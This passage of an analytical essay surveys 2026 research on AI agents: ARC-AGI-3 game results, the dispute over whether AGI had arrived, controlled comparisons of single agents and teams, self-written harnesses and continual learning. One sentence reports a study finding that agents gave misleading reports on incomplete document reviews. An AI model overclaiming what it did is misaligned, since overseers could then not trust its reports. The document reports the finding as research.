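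Better models may also owe some of their gains to practice on similar games. The foundation saw signs of this with its earlier puzzles, when Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning without having been told it. After Opus 5's jump in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discussed a private puzzle-game benchmark on which the gains looked narrower, which could mean that Anthropic had trained the model on this genre. The foundation attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

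The line between model and harness also moves over time. In 2022 researchers got better answers from language models by prompting them to reason step by step. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do this without such prompts. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harness research to end up inside models in the same way. If today's models do lack only organisation, developers may then supply it by training new models that organise themselves rather than by organising the existing ones.

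### The argument over whether AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

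Within days, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such declaration that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

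ARC Prize disagreed. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change", but the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Part of the dispute was about which scores to compare. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8. It also objected that an assembled system had scored the 99.9 percent, while OpenAI was selling a model. This objection is weaker, because any customer can turn on the same settings. The 99.9 was also the best of six runs at different levels of effort, but the six averaged 98.3, so picking the best made little difference.

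The larger disagreement was about what would count as AGI. Brockman and Huang named no test that Astra could have failed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was very efficient in the number of actions it took. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

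Results on these games can't show whether Astra could learn *any* skill. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and its report on Astra explains why. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal, and all the games share one narrow format. A player has to discover the goal but never has to decide what is worth achieving. Much real work requires that decision, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks suggest that models are still weaker at such work.

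ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. The best models still fall short of this requirement, since Fable 5.2 scores about 80 percent. But the requirement is debatable, because the standard harness withholds a model's earlier thoughts, while every human tester could remember their own.

The games also pause while the player thinks. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Sol's average score on four other game benchmarks fell by 34.5 points to 17.6 when the game kept running while it reasoned. A much smaller model trained for such games lost only 4.4 points and scored 29.5. Better memory alone wouldn't make Sol fast enough, but dividing the work between two models might. TaskFrame pairs a broad model that plans with a fast, specialised one that works the controls. It won 51 percent of its fights in Minecraft, compared with 31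 percent for a rival system that used a single model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

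## Several agents against one: controlled comparisons

Besides memory and tools, organisation involves dividing work among several systems and combining what they produce. If that is what existing systems lack, a team of them should be able to do things that no member can do alone.

A team that beats one of its members doesn't necessarily show that organising the agents helped, because the team has usually done more computation. Suppose an agent solves a hard programming problem 20 percent of the time, and a test program recognises correct solutions. Ten copies working separately will find at least one solution about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), without dividing the task or communicating. One agent making ten fresh attempts would do equally well. A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent as much computation as the whole team.

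### One agent or a team on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, test and form of organisation. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests that involve many steps and using tools. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and the same budget of about 4,800 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

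The teams took four forms. *Independent* agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. Members of a *decentralised* team debated as equals, and a *hybrid* team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion among members.

| Test | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
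|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Work of a junior financial analyst | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Planning how to craft objects in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
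| Common office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |

Across all tests and types of team, the average change was −0.3 percent. Teams did better on the financial tasks because these divide naturally. One agent can study the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which all the agents could already see, so only the third had necessary work.

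On the financial task, centralised organisation raised success from 35 to 63 percent without a larger budget or a better model, as premise 3 predicts. The task also resembles the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues use to illustrate patchwork AGI. But each agent was a broad language model, and the gain depended on a kind of task that people already know how to divide.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, since there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much effort as before. The estimate correctly predicted whether extra agents would help or harm in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of the two programming tests. It is still rough, because the office tasks are an exception and the statistical term behind the threshold is no longer clearly different from zero once the analysis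 accounts for having only six tests.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures come from the agents' logs and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification also didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors. The independent teams had no vote or check of any kind, which a designer could easily add.

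The small token budget probably hurt the teams too. Three agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,600 each, and they use some of them for messages. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, while a single agent took about seven. A team may need a large budget before its members have anything useful to share.

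### What a message can't contain

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single agent, and M the message that one team member writes from C for another. Their argument runs:

1. The writer produces M from C alone, so somebody who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M.
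2. M therefore carries at most as much information about the answer as C does. In symbols, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality.
3. Anybody who has C can write M themselves and then use whatever method the message's reader would have used.
4. So the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

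Suppose a crime has four equally likely suspects and the case file identifies the culprit. The file carries two bits of information about who did it. A summary that narrows the suspects to two carries one bit, so its reader can guess correctly at most half the time.

The argument applies only if the team has no information that the single agent lacks, which excludes teams whose members can search databases closed to the single agent. The single agent must also make perfect use of its context, but real models often overlook things in long or confusing texts. If the agent in effect reads only a damaged version of C, the inequality no longer determines whether the agent or the team will do better.

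The inequality also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. A message that gives the factors of 8,633 contains no more information than the number itself, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. An agent with unlimited time could always do that work itself, but the theorem doesn't show that it could do so with a fixed amount of computation.

Tran and Kiela therefore tested four models on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team and capped the tokens each system could use for thinking. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.8. At 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6 and the best team 42.3. The teams clearly won only at 100 tokens, where debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single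 agent 29.0. Tran and Kiela discount that result because the models barely reason with so few tokens.

These results count against teams as a way of answering such questions, but the better team designs almost matched the single agent at the largest budget. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in stages clearly beat the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

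*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) also reports that discussion among agents outperforms a lone agent when every agent has the full information. The gain was clear for GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, and smaller for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This is compatible with the theorem, since none of these models uses its information perfectly. Discussion also takes extra computation, which may explain part of the gain.

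### Equal information instead of equal computation

A team can have an unfair advantage in information as well as in computation. Ao and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that if one system has more tools or more retrieved text than another, we cannot tell whether organisation caused its better result.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, responded to this warning. They gave five kinds of team the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, basic instructions and limit on the length of each reply, but let total computation vary. They argue that how a team uses computation is part of how it is organised. A three-stage pipeline, for example, reads more text than three agents working separately, because each stage passes text to the next. Equalising total computation would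 have meant cutting some teams short or giving others pointless work.

The teams forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site, without searching the web. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

| Team | Brier score | Tokens per question |
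|---|---|---|
| Three-stage pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The market's own prices scored 0.152. The orchestrator used three times as many tokens as the independent forecasters and did no better. The pipeline's small lead may be due to chance or to the extra computation.

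This design suits a buyer who wants to know what each kind of team delivers and costs. It is less useful for testing premise 3, because it can't separate the effect of good organisation from the effect of doing more work. It also has no ordinary single agent as a baseline, so it can compare ways of organising a team but can't show whether using a team was worthwhile.

### Long chains and checkers

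Checking each step matters even more on long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step is 99 percent reliable, and any error ruins the result. The job then succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent of the time. If a checker catches 90 percent of errors and someone corrects each one it catches, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the job succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for organisation, because the success rate rises without any worker becoming more skilled.

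How much a checker helps depends on its own mistakes.

| Checker | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Would catch 90%, but shares the blind spots behind half of them | 0.55% | 58% |
| Catches 90%, but also spoils one correct step in 100 | 1.09% | 33% |

*When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that a separate verification step raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on a test of office questions by 0.75 points compared with letting the model verify its own work. On spreadsheet tasks, the step lowered the model's success by 6.79 points compared with an ordinary agent. Its explanation is that verification helps when it corrects an omission and hurts when it prompts the model to revise a correct decision.

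*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed sets of documents, with instructions that either required or forbade them to use other agents. The models read more of the material when they delegated, but their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The calculation for 100 steps assumes that every step is equally reliable, but a model's accuracy often falls as its context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use this decline to explain why some studies favour single agents and others favour teams. A fresh agent starts with a clear context, but the summary it receives may leave something out.

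To make the trade-off exact, they measure loss as −log(probability of success), so that the losses from successive steps add up. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the context, each token there adds λ to the loss per step, a summary takes *s* tokens, and each handoff costs a loss of *h*. Using a new agent for every step then beats a single agent if the number of steps is greater than

2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*).

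In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, with *k* = 400, *s* = 300, λ = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so the chain of agents does better than a single agent from 22 transactions onwards. If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, λ is zero and handing over never helps, which is Tran and Kiela's result.

Anchan and Sen then ran a real ledger task. From the behaviour of single agents and of single handoffs, they predicted that the chain would start to beat the single agent at about 10 steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested only one model on one task, and they didn't observe the point where the chain starts to win because they tried nothing shorter than 20 steps.

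They also point out that a single agent can get the same benefit without a second agent by clearing its own context and keeping a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited in a similar way on the unfamiliar games when OpenAI turned on compaction.

Meyerson and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen discuss, give the most extreme example of a long chain. Their system of agents solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs, in a million steps without an error. A system must average at most about one error in 1.4 million steps to have even a 50 percent chance of doing that. Each agent saw only what it needed for one move, and several agents voted on every move. This is a clear case of organised agents achieving what no single agent came close to, but the task was very favourable because the puzzle has a simple known procedure and every step is the same kind of small, precise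 decision.

### Small teams that share a noticeboard

The best equal-budget result for teams comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They gave 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours each on difficult technical tasks, ranging from speeding up programs for graphics chips to formalising mathematics. The copies worked either separately or in ten teams of ten. A program scored every attempt, and only the best result counted. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, only a shared forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored.

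The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The largest gain was on formalising a proof of Carleson's theorem, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

Separate agents have an advantage in numbers, because 100 attempts give more chances of a lucky one than ten do. If scores vary normally with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is

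μ + σ*a*ₙ,

where *a*ₙ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts a best score of about 82. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts 92. Collaboration raised the average by more than the extra attempts were worth.

On that task, giving a lone agent more time helped much less than adding a second agent. Doubling the session from 6 to 12 hours raised the lone agent's mean score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours gained 5.4 points.

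Wang and colleagues found that using a larger team or adding an orchestrator hurt performance. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks they tried, probably because members copied one another and settled on one approach too early. When they replaced the forum with an orchestrator on three tasks, the teams did worse than separate agents, because workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it. This is some evidence against having a central organiser assign every part of the work, though Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator helped most with financial analysis.

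Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so the "best of ten teams" figure rests on little more than one set of ten. The results also depend on the scoring program, because without it somebody would have to decide which team's answer to trust.

### An enormous proof

A larger team succeeded on a task with even stricter checking. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

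Organisation was crucial. In earlier attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped to build Prove2Me, describes the platform's key idea as one tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used the tree to see what still needed proving, choose their next task and find results to reuse.

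The agents also corrected one another. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent showed another that a claim in its planned proof was wrong, and the second agent abandoned the plan.

The agents produced about six billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need nearly two years to write that much, so it could not have done the team's work in 11 days. Nobody tested one agent with the same platform and the same total budget, which would have separated the effect of organisation from that of computation.

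This project is the strongest evidence that organisation can extend what AI systems achieve, but it is limited evidence about narrow ones, because Anthropic's agents ran on a general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent could read an unfamiliar statement, judge whether it was true, plan a proof and criticise somebody else's. A collection of chess and translation programs could not have used Prove2Me, because it would have lacked these abilities.

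People also supplied much of the structure. The agents in the Fermat run followed a published human proof, built on Lean's existing library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, so mathematicians had already worked out the overall argument and many of the ways to divide it into parts. During the run itself, however, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, and the researcher Tianyi Peng only occasionally suggested priorities.

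Finally, Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, and most other work has no checker like it. If each of 29,511 theorems independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects an invalid proof immediately, so a mistake wastes time but doesn't spoil the result.

### Teams of different specialists

Most of these studies test teams made up of copies of one model. The argument about narrow systems concerns teams whose members have different skills, and there is less evidence about those.

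Combining the leading models would gain little over using the best one alone. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares them on 14 benchmarks and finds that GPT-5.6 Sol averages 97.6 percent of the best score on each. Always choosing the best model for each benchmark would add only 2.4 points, and choosing between just Sol and Claude Fable 5 would achieve that full gain. Choosing a model for each question could gain more, but routers have been poor at that.

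*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the most accurate models made similar predictions and probably shared blind spots, so a slightly weaker but different model could help a team more. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compared mixed teams with the best team of identical models at the same cost. Some mixed teams did better and others did worse, and the two largest losses were in fixing software.

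Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. Centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, while decentralised teams scored 2.0 points higher. They also found that the workers' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers scored 42 percent, compared with 32 percent for a team of only strong models. This is some evidence that an orchestrator can be less capable than the agents it directs, although this one was still a broad language model.

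*KALAVAI* (2026) comes closest to testing the case the argument describes. It starts with three copies of a small language model and trains one on code, one on science and one on fiction. It then joins them into a single system and compares this with one model that had the same total amount of training, spread over all three subjects. It measures loss, the error in predicting text, averaged over the subjects.

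| System (410 million parameters) | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 2.404 |
| One model trained on everything | 2.229 |
| Three specialists joined together | 2.218 |

Joining the specialists cut the loss by 7.7 percent compared with the best single specialist, so organising them helped. Compared with the broadly trained model, the reduction was 0.47 percent, and it fell to 0.34 percent for models with a billion parameters. The broad model predicted fiction better than the fiction specialist did, so training on the other subjects seems to have helped.

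Organised specialists can thus match a generalist on the subjects they cover between them. These specialists were all trained from the same model, which had already learned some language, so they are easier to join than programs with nothing in common. The comparison also covers only code, science and fiction. Testing both systems on a fourth subject, such as law, would show whether the joined specialists can handle work none of them was trained for.

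## Can a system build its own organisation for new tasks?

According to Premise 4, engineers can build the missing organisation. They clearly can for particular kinds of task, since harnesses have finished every public game in ARC-AGI-3. Critics are concerned with new kinds of task. If engineers have to study each one and redesign the system for it, then the engineers are doing the adapting, much as the generality of Amazon Mechanical Turk comes from its workers.

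A fair test of premise 4 measures how well a system improves at unfamiliar work after its designers have stopped helping. Human design isn't a problem in itself. Suppose a company gives its system 100 new kinds of work. If engineers spent five years designing the system and then left it alone, the system deserves the credit for any success at the new work. But if they spend a week adjusting it for each kind, they do about two years of adapting, and much of the system's apparent flexibility comes from them.

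### Changing the harness or changing the weights

A system can keep what it learns in its harness or in its model's weights. It can change the harness by writing notes, saving programs, making new tools or rewriting its own instructions, while the model stays the same. Training can change the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, explain why changing the harness is appealing. An update is cheap and takes effect at once, whereas retraining a language model after every session would be prohibitively expensive. Training the model on a few recent sessions also tends to damage its general abilities. People can read a note in the harness and delete it if it is wrong.

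But a note helps only if the model has it at the right moment and can use it. It is easy to write down that a client puts the month before the day, but much harder to write down how to tell a promising research idea from a dull one. Training can improve that kind of judgement without anybody writing it down, and the improvement may extend to tasks the notes don't cover.

### Models that write their own harness

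Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can do the engineers' job. They asked seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, to build a harness for ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without any human edits or advice. Each of these nine combinations did it three times, for 27 independent runs. Each run had four steps:

1. The model starts with a nearly empty folder, which contains the rules of the test and a way to call the model during play. It writes a complete harness, using an ordinary coding tool.
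2. The harness plays five development games.
3. The model studies its code, the record of play, the scores and the costs. It can then revise anything, or leave the harness alone.
4. The revised harness plays the same five games, and the model gets a second chance to revise it.

Lehmann and Vahdati then tried all three versions on twenty held-out games, which had played no part in the building or the revisions.

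The first versions' held-out scores ranged from 0 to 97.14, with an average of 24.54. The near-perfect first versions came from GPT-6 Astra, whose final versions all scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Astra thus organised itself almost completely for these games, which is good evidence for premise 4. This is weaker evidence about organisation, because Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private games with little more than a usable memory.

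The revisions helped much less. From the first version to the last, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95 percent interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average benefit could be nothing or could be quite useful. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the **adaptation gap**. If *D*₀ and *D*₂ are the first and last versions' average scores on the development games, and *T*₀ and *T*₂ their scores on the held-out games, the gap is

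(*D*₂ − *D*₀) − (*T*₂ − *T*₀) = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62.

Its interval, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero. About two thirds of the apparent improvement did not carry over to other games, even though the two sets of games had been about equally hard for the first versions.

The average change was small, but scores in individual runs changed a lot in both directions. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its harness's limit on the number of decisions, described the objects on the screen better and kept a memory of finished levels. Its held-out score rose from 20 to 54 over the two revisions. In another run, the same model's score fell from 28 to 13. Repeated tests of both runs confirmed the rise and the fall, so the changes weren't just due to luck during play.

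The models were poor at deciding when to stop revising. They could have kept an existing harness at any stage, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Simply keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the five development games would have done better.

| Version kept | Average held-out score | Gain over first version | Runs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 24.54 | – | – |
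| Second revision | 27.34 | 2.80 | 12 of 27 |
| Best on the development games | 29.06 | 4.53 | 5 of 27 |
| Best on the held-out games, chosen in hindsight | 30.66 | 6.13 | 0 of 27 |

The interval for the rule's gain, from 0.81 to 8.68, excludes zero, but Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a test on new runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.95 with its own final harnesses and 100 on the same twenty games with Tycho, one of the harnesses that people built. Even choosing with perfect hindsight would have gained only 6.13 points, so better choosing would not have closed that gap.

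That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Tycho's developers could draw on all the public games, and Lehmann and Vahdati told the models to be economical. The harnesses Opus 5 built called it only 14 to 18 times per game, while Tycho called it about 600 times. A model told to use calls freely might have built something closer to Tycho.

Weak players also gained little from a strong model's harness. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 1 to 6 points more with harnesses that Sol had built than with their own.

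The study covers only two revisions and one set of development games, and with 27 runs it could reliably detect only average gains of about 6.5 points or more. All the games share one format, so even a large gain on held-out games would have shown only that the models could prepare for new games of a familiar kind, which is easier than organising themselves for a new kind of work.

### When an improved harness carries over

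The best evidence that improvements a system makes to itself can carry over to new tasks comes from software repair. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) began with a harness that gave GPT-5.4 a command line and little else. Its method automatically improved the harness using 50 tasks, each a real fault in a Python project, and the improved harness was then tested on 450 other tasks. The success rate on those 450 rose from 51.6 to 60.4 percent. An earlier method for evolving harnesses, starting from the same harness, reached 54.7 percent and took four times as many rounds.

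The new harness also helped a model that wasn't used to develop it. With no further changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 70.0 to 73.8 percent on all 500 tasks. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the harness's improvements are generally useful and don't just correct problems specific to GPT-5.4.

Most of the improvement came from one rule, which bans any change that mentions a particular task, test or file and requires the model to ask of each idea, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" With this rule alone, success on the 450 tasks reached 58.4 percent after two rounds. Zhang and colleagues then let the agent report what had hindered it, which raised its score on the 50 practice tasks but lowered its score on the other 450 to 55.8 percent. They recovered the loss by developing code and instruction changes separately before merging them.

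People supplied the most valuable idea, the rule about what generalises. But a defender of premise 4 can fairly count that rule as part of the original design, because people supplied it only once and it isn't about any particular program. The greater limitation is that all 500 tasks are repairs to the same twelve projects, so the harness transferred to new faults but nobody tried it on a different kind of work.

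Even this much transfer isn't guaranteed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, from July 2026, split a benchmark of command-line tasks into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, average success on the final test was 63.2 percent both before and after the changes to the harness.

In the same work, most of the apparent benefit of better organisation came from making more attempts. On a single attempt, the original harness solved 67.6 percent of the tasks and the automatic method's harnesses solved 69.7 percent. When a checking program could pick out a successful attempt from several, the automatic method's harnesses solved 79.0 percent, but five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0 percent on a similar budget.

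These results may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Scores on the command-line test may depend little on the harness, since a strong model can do most of the solvable tasks with just a command line. Zhang and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning, which may have left more weaknesses for a harness to correct.

The results were much better when a model adapted its harness to a task while working on it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra raised their ARC-AGI-3 scores by about 80 percent this way. The models could write notes, procedures and tools at any point, and they wrote programs to compare successive frames and mark routes. On the game TR87, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The gains were smaller on five long simulation games, including one about running a theme park, where Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

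This kind of adaptation is the most direct answer to the critics, because nobody redesigned the system between games. People had designed the means of changing the harness, but the models decided what to change. Adapting was easier because the games frequently show whether the player is making progress, so a model can tell which of its changes work. It also helped that each game got its own version of the harness, so no single version had to work for all of them.

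### Getting better at one job and worse at another

A system that works for months has to handle many kinds of task. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) examined what happens when a harness keeps changing to suit the latest task. One method raised a coding agent's success rate at repairing faults from 82 to 94 percent, but the rate fell to 32 percent after five more rounds of improvement on a different task, adding features to programs. When the second task was writing tests, the agent lost almost all of its ability to make repairs.

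To write a good test for a fault, the agent had learned to change the program temporarily, check that the test detected the difference, and then undo the change. Most of the new failures occurred because checks that suited writing tests blocked correct repairs, which need the change to stay.

This system could easily have kept its old skill, unlike a trained network that forgets, because the earlier harness is a set of files. An engineer can save a copy and use it whenever a repair comes in. A system could do the same for itself if it can identify the kind of job it has been given. Repairs and tests are easy to tell apart, but there may be no saved harness that suits a new kind of job.

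Subtler differences are harder to handle. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent first practised on requests that left out necessary details, so it had to ask the user for them. It then practised on complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. With one method, which rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent gained 15.5 points on the incomplete requests but kept only 2.5 of them after practising on the complete ones. Both lessons were correct, but the agent also needed to learn when each applied.

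Retrieving the most similar past case didn't fully solve this, because two requests can look alike and need different treatment. Still, all three methods that Chen and colleagues tried produced a net gain, averaging between 1.4 and 3.7 points over four sequences of tasks. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) similarly reports that agents can benefit from a changing harness but don't reliably keep their old abilities. The worst loss was 34.7 percent when the harness gained new agents, 5.3 percent when it gained new tools, and 4.0 percent when it gained new written skills.

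### Notes and training compared

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two routes on the same scale. The test is a stream of 200 coloured-grid puzzles, each following one of 25 hidden rules. Each rule appears eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The learner can ask for up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts on each puzzle. Each example or wrong attempt adds one penalty point, and failing the puzzle gives the full penalty of 16.

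After the stream, Lenton and colleagues stop the learning and give two tests. The first has new puzzles that use the 25 familiar rules, and it measures memorisation. The second has 100 puzzles with rules that never appeared in the stream, and it measures generalisation. If *U* is what the learner spends on a test, and *U*₀ is what the same system spends when its memory is wiped before every puzzle, the share saved is

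(*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀.

If a learner uses 8 units per puzzle and a copy that retains nothing from earlier puzzles uses 10, the learner uses 20 percent fewer. This difference measures the benefit of what the learner retained, regardless of its initial ability.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the system kept | Model | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
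|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, in an ordinary harness | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
| The worked examples it had paid for | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
| One program for each rule | Qwen | 65% | 3% |
| Notes and programs, with expert instructions | GLM | 74% | 7% |
| Changed weights | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

Only changing the weights had an effect clearly different from zero on unseen rules. Stored programs worked very well for rules that came back, but a program that reflects a grid doesn't help when the new rule is to fill in holes. A better method of storage could in principle have helped, because the familiar and unseen rules share many basic operations, but none of the systems that kept notes or programs measurably benefited from this overlap.

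Training taught Qwen more than how to operate its harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without one. After training, it solved between 47 and 52.

Qwen had help from GLM, however. The training made Qwen imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen reached, and GLM had expert instructions on how to play. Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen without a stronger teacher, but those attempts failed. The generality Qwen gained therefore came partly from a more capable model and from the people who wrote the instructions. But when GLM's help came as written notes instead of training, it had little effect on how this small model handled unseen rules, even when GLM played the whole stream and wrote every note and program itself.

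A stronger model might make better use of notes. Lenton and colleagues tried GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses, and it also saved nothing measurable on unseen rules, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model. But they did not test the leading models of late 2026, and most runs used the easiest of three sets of puzzles. They also trained only Qwen, so the results don't show how much training would add to a model that already learns well from a few examples.

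### Is lasting learning the missing ingredient?

Some researchers think these failures share a cause: today's models stop learning when their training ends. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that "all learning is continual" and that only recent habits in AI have made it necessary to add the word "continual". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, so a system's beliefs will need constant correction. Sutton credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

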